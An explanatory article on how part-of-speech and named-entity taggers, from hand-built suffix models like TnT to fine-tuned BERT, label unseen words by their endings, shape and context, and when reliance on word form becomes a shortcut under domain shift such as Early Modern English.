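# How pretrained language models label unseen words by their surface form under domain shift

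## Taggers, unseen words and shortcuts

A tagger is a program that assigns a label to each word of a text. In part-of-speech tagging, the label is a grammatical class, such as noun, verb or adverb. In named entity recognition, it marks words that name a person, place, organisation or other kind of thing, such as a drug. Taggers learn from hand-labelled text, and any new text contains words that the hand-labelled text lacks. Taggers still label many of these words correctly because spelling often indicates the right label. An unfamiliar English word ending in *-ly* is usually an adverb, and a capitalised one in the middle of a sentence is usually a name. These cues can also mislead, as with *friendly*, which is an adjective.

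The grammatical classes are very old. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, go back to a sketch of Greek grammar from about 100 BC, traditionally the work of Dionysius Thrax of Alexandria, which already listed noun, verb, pronoun, preposition and adverb among its eight. Entity labels need one extra device, since a name can run over several words. The usual scheme marks the word that begins a name with B, any word that continues it with I, and everything outside names with O. A short sentence with both sets of labels looks like this:

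| Word | Part of speech | Entity label |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | proper noun | B-PER |
| Torres | proper noun | I-PER |
| quickly | adverb | O |
| left | verb | O |
| Oslo | proper noun | B-LOC |

PER and LOC stand for person and location. With *n* kinds of entity, the scheme has 2*n* + 1 labels: a B and an I for each kind, plus O. Both tasks then require choosing one label per word, so the same kind of model can do either.

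### From a pretrained model to a tagger

Most current taggers start from a language model that has been trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining. BERT, the Google model behind much of the research on tagging, was pretrained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. During pretraining, 15% of the words are hidden at random, and the model has to fill them in from the words around them. The resulting network turns each word of a sentence into a vector (a long list of numbers) that depends on both the word and the rest of the sentence.

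Turning this into a tagger takes little. Han and Eisenstein (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextualized Embeddings for Sequence Labeling*, set out the standard recipe. The network takes in a sentence $w_1, \dots, w_T$ and returns vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$. A classification layer on top holds one weight vector $\beta_y$ for each label $y$, and the probability of label $y$ for word $t$ is

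$$p(y_t = y \mid w_{1:T}) = \frac{\exp(\beta_y \cdot x_t)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\beta_{y'} \cdot x_t)}.$$

The tagger outputs the label with the highest probability. The layer's only input is the vector $x_t$, which the network builds from pieces of the word's spelling and from the neighbouring words. Because $x_t$ already combines the two kinds of evidence, a correct label doesn't show which kind determined it. This causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

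Fine-tuning is further training on labelled text, in which the error on each label is passed back through the classification layer into the network and changes the vectors it produces. Han and Eisenstein measured its effect on tagging English from the fifteenth to the seventeenth century, using labelled text from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of twentieth-century English. The kind of text that supplies the labels is the source domain, the kind to be tagged is the target domain, and the difference between them is domain shift. Here the two domains differ in spelling (*marsch waulle* for *marsh wall*), capitals on common nouns (*Writs*, *Juryes*) and grammar (*hath*, *thee*).

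When Han and Eisenstein froze the network and trained only the classification layer, the tagger got 91.4% of words right on the source domain and 77.7% on the target. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 98.2% and 85.3%, leaving the target about 13 points behind. Some of the target errors come from differences in annotation conventions rather than in language. The Penn Treebank's annotators gave every *to* the same special tag, while those of the historical corpus tagged the *to* in *to study* differently from the *to* in *to Italy*.

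Accuracy figures also depend on whether one counts types or tokens. A type is a distinct word form, and a token is one occurrence of it in running text. The pronoun *thee* is a single type, but it has 272 tokens in Han and Eisenstein's data, and a BERT-based tagger mislabelled 216 of them. Some words in their historical test set never occur in the Penn Treebank's training portion. Of these, 52.7% of the types but 82.2% of the tokens also occur in the rest of the historical corpus. The token figure is higher because words that occur in both parts of the corpus tend to be common.

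### Three senses of "unseen"

Han and Eisenstein call a word out-of-vocabulary (OOV) if it does not occur in the labelled source text, and in-vocabulary (IV) if it does. This is the natural definition for a tagger, because training provides no labels for OOV words. *Contextual Embeddings* (2020) treats the distinction as a matter of degree. It scores each word as one divided by the number of times the word occurs in the labelled training data, or infinity if it never occurs, on the reasoning that rarer words should be harder to classify.

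A word can be OOV in this sense and still be familiar to the pretrained model. *Pneumonia*, for example, might be missing from a modest sample of labelled news but occur thousands of times in Wikipedia. If a tagger then labels the word as a noun, it may not have used the ending, because the model had already learned in pretraining to represent the word like other nouns. A study that ignores pretraining exposure, which is how often a word occurred in the pretraining text, will attribute to spelling what the model learned about the word itself.

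It is much harder to establish that a word is absent from the pretraining text, because that text is enormous and few developers publish it. Researchers therefore use nonce (invented) words. In *What's in a Name?*, a study of how language models respond to drug names, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to invented stems that appear in neither Wikipedia nor the Merriam-Webster dictionary, then searched Google to confirm that no drug with the resulting name existed. One result is *dimicillin*. A model's exposure to the whole word is close to zero, but the ending *-cillin* occurs in *ampicillin* and many other real names. The real ending is deliberate, because any properties a model attributes to *dimicillin* most likely come from it.

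In an older usage, an unseen word is one missing from the model's own vocabulary, the list of units for which it stores a vector. In the tagging experiments of *Deep learning models for representing out-of-vocabulary words* (2020), such a word received a vector of zeros unless some special method supplied a better one. The network then could not tell these words apart by their endings or capital letters and could use only the context. BERT and its successors split rare words into smaller pieces that are in their vocabulary, so words are now almost never missing in this sense. This change also removed a safeguard, because a tagger that receives only zeros for a word cannot be misled by its suffix.

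Claims that a tagger "handles unseen words" can therefore mean different things. A historical spelling such as *vnto* is missing from the labelled news text, but it presumably appears, though rarely, in web-scale pretraining text, and a modern tokenizer can easily encode it.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ from it systematically. Most later work starts from this definition. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels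 (moons are smaller) or by position. All three rules do equally well on a held-out test set with the same arrangement. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on position.

The definition depends on which solution was intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". In the example of stars and moons, shape was clearly the intended cue. It is less clear whether a tagger is meant to use word endings. Under this definition, a high score on held-out source text is no evidence that a tagger avoids shortcuts. A low score on the target domain doesn't prove that it uses one either, because so much else changes between a newspaper and a Tudor statute.

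Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, treat a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the true one on every training input and is shorter to describe. Their subject is multi-step reasoning, but the idea carries over easily to tagging. "Words in *-ly* are adverbs" is a shorter rule than one that weighs the ending against the sentence. If the labelled text has no exceptions to the shorter rule, nothing in it favours the longer one, so training can settle on the shortcut.

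Some evidence suggests that models learn such rules during fine-tuning. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, examined BERT on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where models tend to rely on superficial overlap between the two. They found no trace of these heuristics in the pretrained model. The heuristics emerged with fine-tuning and changed as the fine-tuning datasets grew. Word endings may well behave differently, because the link between *-ly* and adverbs is a fact of English rather than a quirk of one labelled dataset, and a model can learn it during pretraining.

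### Two views of a suffix

People constantly rely on word form. *Sensitivity to Inflectional Morphemes in the Absence of Meaning* describes Jean Berko's classic experiment, in which the experimenter told children about a man who knows how to *gling* and asked what he did yesterday. Children as young as four could inflect such invented words.

Adults also benefit from endings when they learn new words by reading. In *The role of morphology in novel word learning*, Solaja and Crepaldi (2024) tracked the eye movements of Italian readers as they read invented words ten times each in ordinary sentences. Some words ended in a real suffix (an English equivalent would be *flibness*), some in a common but meaningless string (*fliban*) and some in a rare one (*flibov*). Readers learned the suffixed words more easily and recognised them better afterwards. Solaja and Crepaldi also note that endings can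 mislead, since a *corner* is not someone who corns and *irony* is not made of iron.

On one view, a tagger that labels an unknown *-ly* word as an adverb is generalising, just as any competent reader would. The suffix is real evidence about the word's class. Sometimes it is the only evidence, as in *she looked sad* and *she looked sadly*, where the surrounding words are the same and only the ending separates adjective from adverb.

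The opposing view holds that the tagger uses a cue that happens to correlate with the label and would give the same answer if the word meant something else. Mo and colleagues use the phrase "morphological shortcut" for predictions that rest on a word's form rather than on specific knowledge of the thing named. A person who meets *dimicillin* may cautiously guess that it is an antibiotic. Mo and colleagues worry about a model that makes the same guess as confidently as if it were recalling a fact.

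In its strictest form, this second view is that a model should not rely on any single feature. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) examines the position that, in language tasks, every simple correlation between an input feature and a label is spurious. That seems too strong. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two kinds of feature that are both called spurious. A director's name in a film review does not affect whether the review is favourable, so a model should ignore it. The word *not* does affect this, though it never determines the answer alone. A model should use *not*, and goes wrong only when it ignores the rest of the sentence, for instance by calling every review that contains *not* negative.

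Joshi and colleagues make the distinction precise with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced with something else that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacked it would produce the label. Director names score low on both, while *not* scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. How necessary a suffix is depends on the context. In *she looked sadly* the ending is necessary, but in *she quickly left* it hardly matters, since most words that fit the gap are adverbs whatever their spelling. The suffix is never fully sufficient, since *friendly* is an adjective. A tagger is therefore right to use the suffix, but the suffix becomes a shortcut when the tagger relies on it despite evidence that should overrule it.

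### When form and label conflict

That difference is invisible when the ending and the correct label agree. In *She answered the letter drandly*, the invented word is an adverb, and a tagger that follows only the ending labels it correctly, as does one that follows only the rest of the sentence. In *Her drandly brother answered the letter*, the same word has to be an adjective, and most readers will take it as one, like *friendly*. A tagger that still outputs "adverb" is following the ending instead of the rest of the sentence. Geirhos and colleagues call this kind of test cue conflict. Their best-known example is a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image classifiers label as an elephant.

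Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, put a number on such conflicts. Suppose the only labels are adverb and adjective, and take two features: α, whether the word ends in *-ly*, and β, the role the sentence gives it. Let $\Omega_\alpha$ be the pairs of examples that differ in ending but share a role, and $\Omega_\beta$ the pairs that share an ending but differ in role. For each set, compute

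$$S_k(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_{f(X_i), f(X_j)} - \delta_{Y(X_i), Y(X_j)} \;\middle|\; (X_i, X_j) \sim \Omega_k\right],$$

where $f$ gives the model's label, $Y$ gives the correct one, and $\delta$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The ending is a shortcut relative to the role if $S_\alpha(f) < S_\beta(f)$, and the size of the bias is $(S_\beta - S_\alpha)/2$.

A tagger that labels words only by their endings gives *friendly* and *kind* different labels, although both are adjectives, so the pair contributes 0 − 1 = −1 to $S_\alpha$. It gives *friendly* and *quickly* the same label, although their correct labels differ, so that pair contributes 1 − 0 = +1 to $S_\beta$. Every other pair behaves the same way, so the bias is 1, the maximum. A tagger that always labels the role correctly scores 0 on both sets and has no bias.

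Under this definition, whether an ending is a shortcut depends on the model, so the same ending can be a shortcut for one tagger and harmless for another. The bias can be measured only on text where the ending and the correct tag sometimes conflict. If every *-ly* word in a text is an adverb and no other word is, both sets of pairs are empty and the bias is undefined, however crude the tagger's rule. The definition is also easy to satisfy. Li and colleagues prove that if some feature perfectly determines the label, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one shortcut relative to that feature. A positive bias is therefore informative only when the researcher has named the suspect feature, here the ending, in advance.

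Conflict tests have a weakness too, because the conflicting examples tend to be unusual in other ways. Joshi and colleagues found this with RoBERTa, a large pretrained model, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models for this task tend to answer yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. When the overlap was high but the right answer was no, RoBERTa scored 56.2% on pairs from a purpose-built test set and 93.6% on pairs from the ordinary evaluation data. The purpose-built pairs used constructions, such as passives, that are rare in the ordinary data, so those constructions may have caused part of the failure. A tagger that mislabels *drandly* before *brother* may likewise have failed because the sentence was unusual, so a careful test needs a control sentence with the same structure in which the ending and the label agree.

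## How much a word's ending and shape reveal about its label

Taggers built before pretraining give the cleanest measure of how much spelling reveals about a word's label. A tagger trained only on labelled text has no stored information about words missing from that text, so its accuracy on those words comes from their spelling, the rest of the sentence, or some labels being more common than others. Most of the accuracy figures below date from 1996 to 2016. They show how strong the spelling signal is, but current taggers are more accurate.

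### Spelling features written by hand

Ratnaparkhi, in *A Maximum Entropy Model for Part-Of-Speech Tagging* (1996), built a tagger out of yes/no features. Each feature joins a fact about the word or its neighbours to a tag. One of them, for example, holds when the word ends in *ing* and the tag is gerund. Training gives every feature $j$ a positive weight $\alpha_j$, and the probability of tag $t$ is

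$$p(t \mid h) = \frac{\prod_j \alpha_j^{f_j(h,t)}}{\sum_{t'} \prod_j \alpha_j^{f_j(h,t')}},$$

where $h$ is the word with its context and $f_j$ is 1 if the feature holds and 0 if it doesn't. A weight above 1 makes the tag more likely, and a weight below 1 makes it less likely.

Ratnaparkhi wrote templates for the features, and a program filled them in from the training text. For a word that occurs at least five times in training, the program records the word itself. For a rarer word, it instead records the first one to four letters, the last one to four letters, and whether the word contains a digit, a capital or a hyphen. For every word, it also records the two words on either side and the two preceding tags. The word *well-heeled*, which occurs only three times in the training text, yields the prefixes *w*, *we*, *wel* and *well*, the suffixes *d*, *ed*, *led* and *eled*, and the hyphen,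 each paired with the adjective tag. The tagger ignores almost any feature that occurs fewer than ten times, so it may well ignore an unusual ending like *eled* but keep *ed*.

Later taggers added word shape, the pattern that remains when every capital becomes X, every lower-case letter x and every digit d. *B-52s* and *F-16s* both have the shape X-ddx, so a tagger can treat them alike even if it has seen only one of them.

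Ratnaparkhi's tagger, trained on *Wall Street Journal* text from the Penn Treebank and tested on later articles from the same newspaper, labeled 96.6% of all words and 85.6% of unseen words correctly. Two earlier taggers that he cites, one with a fixed list of 35 endings and one that learned correction rules, both reached 85% on unseen words. The methods have little in common apart from their use of spelling and context, so accuracy was probably limited by the information in those clues rather than by the technique.

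To find out how much spelling contributes, Savova and Peshkin, in *Part-of-Speech Tagging with Minimal Lexicalization*, rebuilt Ratnaparkhi's feature set in a different probabilistic model and removed parts of it. With only spelling and the neighbouring tags, and no word identities, the tagger mislabelled 11.3% of the newspaper text. It did only slightly better overall with word identities and no spelling features, at 9.3%, and it mislabelled 47.6% of unseen words. Adding back capitalisation alone cut the error on unseen words to 30.6%. The 11.3% is a little less impressive than it sounds, because an affix of up to four letters can be the whole of a short word such as *the* or *with*.

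### The suffix model in TnT

*TnT* (Brants, 2000) matched Ratnaparkhi's accuracy with a simpler design. For each word, TnT multiplies the probability of its tag given the two previous tags by the probability of the word given its tag, and it chooses the tag sequence with the highest product over all words. Both probabilities come from counts in the training text. An unseen word has a count of zero under every tag, so every tag sequence would score zero. TnT instead estimates the probability of an unseen word given its tag from the word's ending.

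An ending here is any final string of letters, whether or not a linguist would call it a suffix. In the *Wall Street Journal* text, 98% of the words ending in *-able* are adjectives, and the rest are nouns such as *cable*. Longer endings are more informative but rarer, so their counts are less reliable. TnT therefore starts from the overall proportions of the tags and corrects them one letter at a time. Write $e_i$ for the last $i$ letters of the word and $\hat{P}$ for a plain proportion in the training counts. Then

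$$P(t \mid e_i) = \frac{\hat{P}(t \mid e_i) + \theta\, P(t \mid e_{i-1})}{1 + \theta}, \qquad P(t \mid e_0) = \hat{P}(t).$$

The constant $\theta$ sets the weight of the shorter ending. Brants sets it to the standard deviation of the tags' overall proportions, usually between 0.03 and 0.10. The recursion stops at the longest ending that occurs in the training text, up to ten letters. TnT keeps separate tables for capitalised and lower-case words, so capitalisation also affects the estimate.

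Suppose that *bookish* is unseen and that the training text has only thirty rare lower-case words: 13 nouns, 10 verbs and 7 adjectives. Suppose also that the three tags have the same proportions in the whole text, so the standard deviation of those proportions is 0.1. Eight of the thirty words end in *-h*, five of those eight in *-sh*, and three of those five in *-ish*: *foolish*, *sluggish* and *abolish*. None ends in *-kish*, so the recursion stops at *-ish*.

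| Ending | Nouns, verbs, adjectives | P(noun) | P(verb) | P(adjective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13, 10, 7 | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| *-h* | 4, 2, 2 | 0.494 | 0.258 | 0.248 |
| *-sh* | 2, 1, 2 | 0.409 | 0.205 | 0.386 |
| *-ish* | 0, 1, 2 | 0.037 | 0.322 | 0.641 |

For example, the last figure in the table is (2/3 + 0.1 × 0.386) / 1.1 = 0.641. No noun in the training text ends in *-ish*, but the shorter endings still give nouns a probability of about 4%. Without it, the tagger could not label *radish* correctly.

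TnT uses the probability of the ending given the tag, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to $P(t \mid e)/P(t)$. This ratio is 2.75 for adjective, 0.97 for verb and 0.09 for noun, so the ending is nearly three times as probable given an adjective as given a verb. TnT multiplies the ending's probability by the probability of the tag given the preceding tags. If the preceding tags favour a verb by more than this factor of nearly three, as they would after *to*, TnT will choose the verb unless the tags that follow make the adjective more probable overall.

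The fixed $\theta$ is crude. An ending that occurs once in training gets a share of 1/1.1, or 91%, of the estimate, the same as one that occurs a thousand times. The original method, which Samuelsson, in *Handling Sparse Data by Successive Abstraction*, derives from first principles, avoids this. It sets

$$\theta = \frac{e^{H}}{\sqrt{12\,n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the ending occurs and $H$ is the entropy (the spread, in natural logarithms) of the estimate for the next shorter ending. The more often an ending occurs, the less the shorter one matters. With the counts above, adjective falls from 0.64 to 0.57 and noun rises from 0.04 to 0.14, a more cautious answer for three observations. Brants nevertheless found that the constant worked well in practice.

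On the Penn Treebank, TnT tagged 85.5% of unseen words and 97.0% of seen words correctly. On German newspaper text, the figures were 89.0% and 97.7%. The size of the training text matters far more for unseen words. With only 1,000 words of labelled English, TnT tagged 95.2% of seen words correctly but 62.2% of unseen ones. One labelled occurrence is often enough to settle a word's tag, but a useful estimate from an ending takes many words that share it.

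### Why rare words stand in for unseen ones

All three methods learn their spelling statistics from rare words only. Ratnaparkhi uses words that occur fewer than five times, Brants uses those that occur ten times or fewer, and Samuelsson suggests fewer than ten or so. This discards most of the labelled data, but the discarded part would mislead the tagger.

Words seen once or twice in a sample are much like the words it missed, because a word that occurs once in a million words of news could easily be absent from a different million. Many frequent words, by contrast, are verbs with irregular forms or belong to small, nearly closed classes such as prepositions, pronouns and determiners. If a tagger counted every occurrence of words ending in *-at*, *that* would dominate the statistics, and an unseen *thermostat* would look like a determiner or a conjunction. In *Morphological features help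 POS tagging of unknown words across language varieties*, Tseng, Jurafsky and Manning found that 41% of the unseen words in a *Wall Street Journal* sample were proper nouns and another 24% were other nouns.

This argument assumes that the new text resembles the old, so domain shift weakens it. Tseng and colleagues trained on news from mainland China and examined the unseen words in three kinds of Mandarin text. Function words and punctuation made up well under 1% of the unseen words in further mainland news, but 11% in text from Hong Kong and 21% in a Taiwanese magazine. Most of these were punctuation marks, such as a different style of quotation mark, but they also included ordinary conjunctions and pronouns. A model of unseen words built from rare nouns and verbs is therefore a poor guide to common words that are missing from the source domain.

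### The same features on Early Modern English

Yang and Eisenstein (2016), in *Part-of-Speech Tagging for Historical English*, tested these cues under a large domain shift. They trained a support vector machine tagger, which labels each word separately, on the Penn Treebank with Ratnaparkhi's templates and ran it on nearly two million words of English written between 1500 and 1710. In this text, 23% of the tokens are OOV. One sentence begins *and drewe vnto hym all ryottours & wylde dysposed persones*. Here *dysposed* and *persones* have modern English endings, but *drewe* and *wylde* do not.

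Yang and Eisenstein then removed one group of features at a time. The figures are percentages of words with the correct tag:

| Features removed | Seen words | Unseen words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.7 | 49.0 | 74.2 |
| neighbouring words | 79.7 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| prefixes | 81.6 | 46.1 | 73.4 |
| suffixes | 81.4 | 38.1 | 71.4 |
| prefixes and suffixes | 81.2 | 34.4 | 70.4 |
| capitals, digits and hyphens | 81.7 | 48.9 | 74.1 |

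Without suffixes, accuracy drops by almost eleven points on unseen words but barely changes on seen words, because the tagger can use the seen words themselves. Without the neighbouring words, accuracy drops by about as much on unseen words and by two points on seen ones.

Capitals, digits and hyphens appear to be worthless here partly because an ablation measures only what a feature adds to the others, and a one-letter prefix already distinguishes *Lord* from *lord*. Texts of the period also capitalise common nouns, which makes capitals a weaker cue, and the most common error on nouns was tagging *Lord* as a proper name.

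Ratnaparkhi got 85.6% accuracy on unseen newspaper words with the same templates, so the shift seems to lower accuracy by more than 35 points. Spelling doesn't account for all of this drop. Accuracy on seen words is also low, and Yang and Eisenstein trace much of this to differences in annotation. Overall accuracy was 87.6% when they trained on texts from 1640 to 1710 and tested on texts from 1500 to 1569 with the same annotation, although the language was also closer. Some of the unseen words were common, and the tagger often labelled *ye* as a noun and *thy* as an adjective. Although 59% of the proper nouns in the historical text were unseen, the tagger still found 88% of all proper nouns, which Yang and Eisenstein attribute to their affixes. Han and Eisenstein's fine-tuned BERT tagger did much better on this period's English than this tagger, whose overall accuracy was 74.2%.

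Training on unlabelled text recovers part of the lost accuracy. Yang and Eisenstein trained an algorithm on unlabelled modern and historical text together to learn which features tend to occur together. This links an unfamiliar spelling to familiar features that appear in the same contexts. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 63.2% on unseen words, but by less than one percentage point on seen words.

Some evidence suggests that taggers also learn endings that belong to one corpus rather than to English. Savova and Peshkin compared 2,420 suffixes taken automatically from the *Wall Street Journal* with 72 suffixes chosen from college-entrance-exam materials. The long list gave fewer word errors on the newspaper (3.9% against 4.4%) but more on the Brown corpus (10.1% against 7.7%), which is more varied in style. They concluded that the long list had absorbed quirks of the newspaper. However, the short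 list did better on the Brown corpus only when the tagger also had a vocabulary of 5,705 words. With a vocabulary of 315 function words, the long list did better there too (10.1% against 11.4%), so the harm depends on what else the tagger can use.

### Where endings reveal less

Word endings are informative in English, but Samuelsson expects them to carry more information in languages with richer morphology, and TnT's higher score on unseen German words fits this. Many new German words are compounds, and the last part of a compound normally determines its word class. For example, *Einkommensteuer* (income tax) is a noun because *Steuer* (tax) is.

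Chinese also forms new words by compounding, but its word endings reveal much less about a word's tag. Tseng and colleagues found that 63% of suffix tokens in a Chinese corpus occur with more than one tag, compared with 31% in English. Chinese has no inflectional endings like *-s* or *-ed*, and its script has no capitals. Its unseen words average 2.4 characters, compared with 7.7 letters in English, and more than 4,000 different characters can serve as affixes, so each one is rare in the training data. Affixes still give some information about the tag, and Tseng and colleagues added a feature that lists the tags each affix character occurred with in training. With this and other features designed for Chinese, accuracy on unseen words from unfamiliar varieties of Chinese rose from 61% to 80%.

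The tag set also matters, because an ending can only separate labels that differ in their endings. In the Penn Treebank's scheme, *-ed* marks both the past tense and the past participle, so a tagger must use the sentence to tell *she walked* from *she has walked*. Finer labels create more such cases. Dipper, in *Morphological and Part-of-Speech Tagging of Historical Language Data* (2011), ran a tagger that uses suffixes on a million words of modern German newspaper text. The same tagger was 95.8% accurate with 54 part-of-speech tags and 79.1% accurate with 270 labels that also mark case, number, gender and similar features. These scores cover all words, so they do not isolate the contribution of endings, but the reason for the drop applies at least as strongly to unseen words. A single German form can fit several combinations of case and number, and its spelling does not show which one is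 meant.

In named entity recognition, capital letters help to find English names but reveal little about their type. *Sara Lee* looks like a person's name but is a food company. Drug names often share endings, whereas film titles such as *Frozen* have no common form.

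## How a pretrained model labels a word it has not seen labelled

Ratnaparkhi's tagger used the last four letters of a rare word because Ratnaparkhi wrote a template for them. A pretrained model has no such templates. It turns each word into a vector, and the word's ending can affect the label only if that vector contains information about the ending.

### From pieces to a label

Suppose a BERT model fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging has to label *templatize* in the sentence *they templatize their reports*. The word does not appear in the labelled text. *Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2021) reports that it is also missing from the English Wikipedia, the main source of BERT's pretraining text. BERT's vocabulary doesn't contain the word, so the tokenizer splits it into four pieces that the vocabulary does contain: *te*, *mp*, *lat* and *ize*.

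The model looks up each piece's vector in a table and combines it with a code for the piece's position in the sentence. The table has one vector for *te*, whatever word it begins, so at this stage the vector for *te* contains no information about *ize*.

The two first come together in the attention layers. As *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) sets out, an attention head multiplies each vector $h_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the head then computes

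$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much piece $j$ contributes to the new vector for piece $i$. The example sentence has seven pieces. Suppose the query of *te* has a dot product of 2 with the key of *ize*, 1 with the key of *they*, and 0 with the other five keys. The weights are then 0.49 for *ize*, 0.18 for *they* and 0.07 for each of the rest, so about half of what this head adds to *te* comes from the suffix. The standard BERT model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so information can reach *te* by many routes.

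The classification layer needs one vector per word. BERT's developers suggested using the vector of the word's first piece for named entity recognition, and many later taggers do the same. Such a tagger labels *templatize* from the final vector of *te*, so the suffix affects the label only to the extent that attention has carried information about it into that vector.

Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, measured how much of it arrives. They froze two multilingual models and trained small classifiers on the vectors of either the first or the last piece of each word. These are their results for multilingual BERT at the sixth of its twelve layers, in per cent:

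| Task | First piece | Last piece |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | 33.0 | 90.7 |
| English verb form | 83.7 | 91.2 |
| Korean part of speech | 84.8 | 93.6 |
| English part of speech | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| English named entities | 91.0 | 90.7 |

Finnish marks case at the end of the noun. In the lowest layers, the last piece of the noun predicted case eight times as well as the first. The gap narrowed in higher layers, but halfway through the network the first piece still held little information about case. When Ács and colleagues let a classifier learn how to weight the pieces, it gave the last piece the highest weight in more than 80% of the words in the grammatical tasks.

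The gap for English parts of speech is only 0.2 points, partly because the tokenizer splits just 14% of English words, and an unsplit word has the same first and last piece. If the whole gap came from the split words, it would be about 1.4 points among them, still far smaller than the gap in Korean.

These figures come from frozen models, and fine-tuning can change how information moves between word pieces. When the tagger mislabels *templatize*, the correction enters the network at *te* and passes back through the attention weights, so it can make *te* draw more on *ize*. Ács and colleagues mention a dependency parser whose developers tried the first piece, the last piece and two ways of combining all the pieces, and found that the choice made no difference.

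Attention between the parts of a word can be strong even without labels. *Does Chinese BERT Encode Word Structure?* (2020) examined a Chinese BERT that splits text into single characters. It found that attention between the first and last characters of a word can reach 50% to 60%, with the strongest weights mostly in layers 3 to 8.

All this requires a network in which each piece's vector can include information from the pieces to its right. In models that process text from left to right, such as GPT and Llama, the vector of *te* contains no information from *ize*. A tagger built on one of these models has to use the vector of the last piece, which still contains no information from the words that follow.

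### Form, context and memory

The vector that the classifier receives combines evidence from form, context and memory. The evidence from form comes from the pieces of *templatize*, especially *ize*. The evidence from context comes from the pronoun before the word and the determiner after it. Memory is what the network's weights stored about this particular word during pretraining. During pretraining the model also learned how words in *-ize* behave, but that knowledge applies to any word containing the piece.

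Context can affect which piece of a word works best for labelling it. Ács and colleagues found that predicting the case of Arabic nouns was the only grammatical task on which a word's first piece worked better than its last. They suggest this is because modern Arabic often drops case endings, so the preceding word, perhaps a preposition, is a better clue to case, and the first piece is closest to that word.

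The balance between form and memory differs from word to word. In the account that Hofmann and colleagues give, models like BERT store the meanings of some complex words and compute the others from their pieces. Common words such as *stabilize* and *realize* have vocabulary entries, and thus vectors, of their own. Other words in *-ize* do not:

| Word | BERT's pieces | Occurrences in English Wikipedia | Main source of meaning |
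|---|---|---|---|
| *mobilize* | *mob*, *ili*, *ze* | 6,904 | network weights |
| *finalize* | *final*, *ize* | 2,540 | network weights |
| *tribalize* | *tribal*, *ize* | 0 | pieces |
| *templatize* | *te*, *mp*, *lat*, *ize* | 0 | pieces |

All four words could be missing from a labelled corpus. A tagger may still have learned enough about *mobilize* in pretraining to label it as a verb, although its last piece, *ze*, is not a suffix. For *templatize*, it can use only the word's pieces and the sentence. Hofmann and colleagues expect the difference to be gradual, since a word that occurs three times in the pretraining text falls between the two.

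In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) traced the stored route inside several large language models, mainly Llama 2. They found that in the first two layers, the last piece of a word draws heavily on the earlier pieces through attention. The feed-forward layers, which process each piece's vector separately, then add a representation of the whole word. For 85% of the words, this addition came before the whole word was recognisable in the vector.

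To check whether a vector stood for a whole word, Kaplan and colleagues inserted it into a prompt asking the model to repeat the word. The model reproduced 64% of the multi-piece words from the vectors of layers 5 to 7, and 77% from at least one layer. It never reproduced the remaining 23%, which it may not have stored. For those words, a tagger would depend on form and context. BERT-based taggers probably work the same way, but this is not established, because Kaplan and colleagues studied left-to-right models and used the vector at each word's last piece.

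The same work suggests that a model represents invented words differently from real ones. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by recombining pieces of real words, keeping each piece in its usual position, so *ing* still came last. A simple classifier distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using only the vector of the last piece at layer 13. It reached only 61% with the second-to-last piece, so the signal arises mainly once the word is complete. A nonce word with a normal ending may therefore put a tagger in a different internal state from a rare real word, and results on nonce words need not carry over to rare real words, or the reverse.

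Accuracy on ordinary text cannot separate the three sources, because they usually lead to the same label. Researchers separate form from context by changing the word or the sentence in controlled ways. Others have examined the internal activations of large language models as they process drug names.

### Why a small labelled set may favour form

Fine-tuning adjusts the network to reduce $-\log p(y)$ for the correct label $y$ of each word. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of $y$ is $p(y) - 1$, so the correction shrinks as the label becomes more probable. If a word's ending alone brings the probability of "adverb" to 0.98, the correction has size 0.02, compared with 0.5 when the correct label has probability 0.5. Training on a word whose ending makes its label nearly certain therefore does little to strengthen the tagger's use of the rest of the sentence, even when the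 sentence also indicates the correct label.

Repetition adds to this effect. Suppose a small labelled corpus has 200 different words in *-ly*, of which 195 are adverbs. Each of the 195 strengthens the same link between ending and label, while most of the words occur only once or twice. The network can learn the five exceptions separately without weakening the link, because they are likely to be common words, such as *early* and *only*. A larger corpus would have more exceptions among its rare words, so the network would more often have to use context to override the ending.

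This argument is based on how training works, and there is a serious objection to it. Pretraining has already taught the network to use context, because filling in hidden words requires it. The vectors for verbs might therefore be grouped together from the start, whatever their spelling, and the classifier would not have to learn a new rule.

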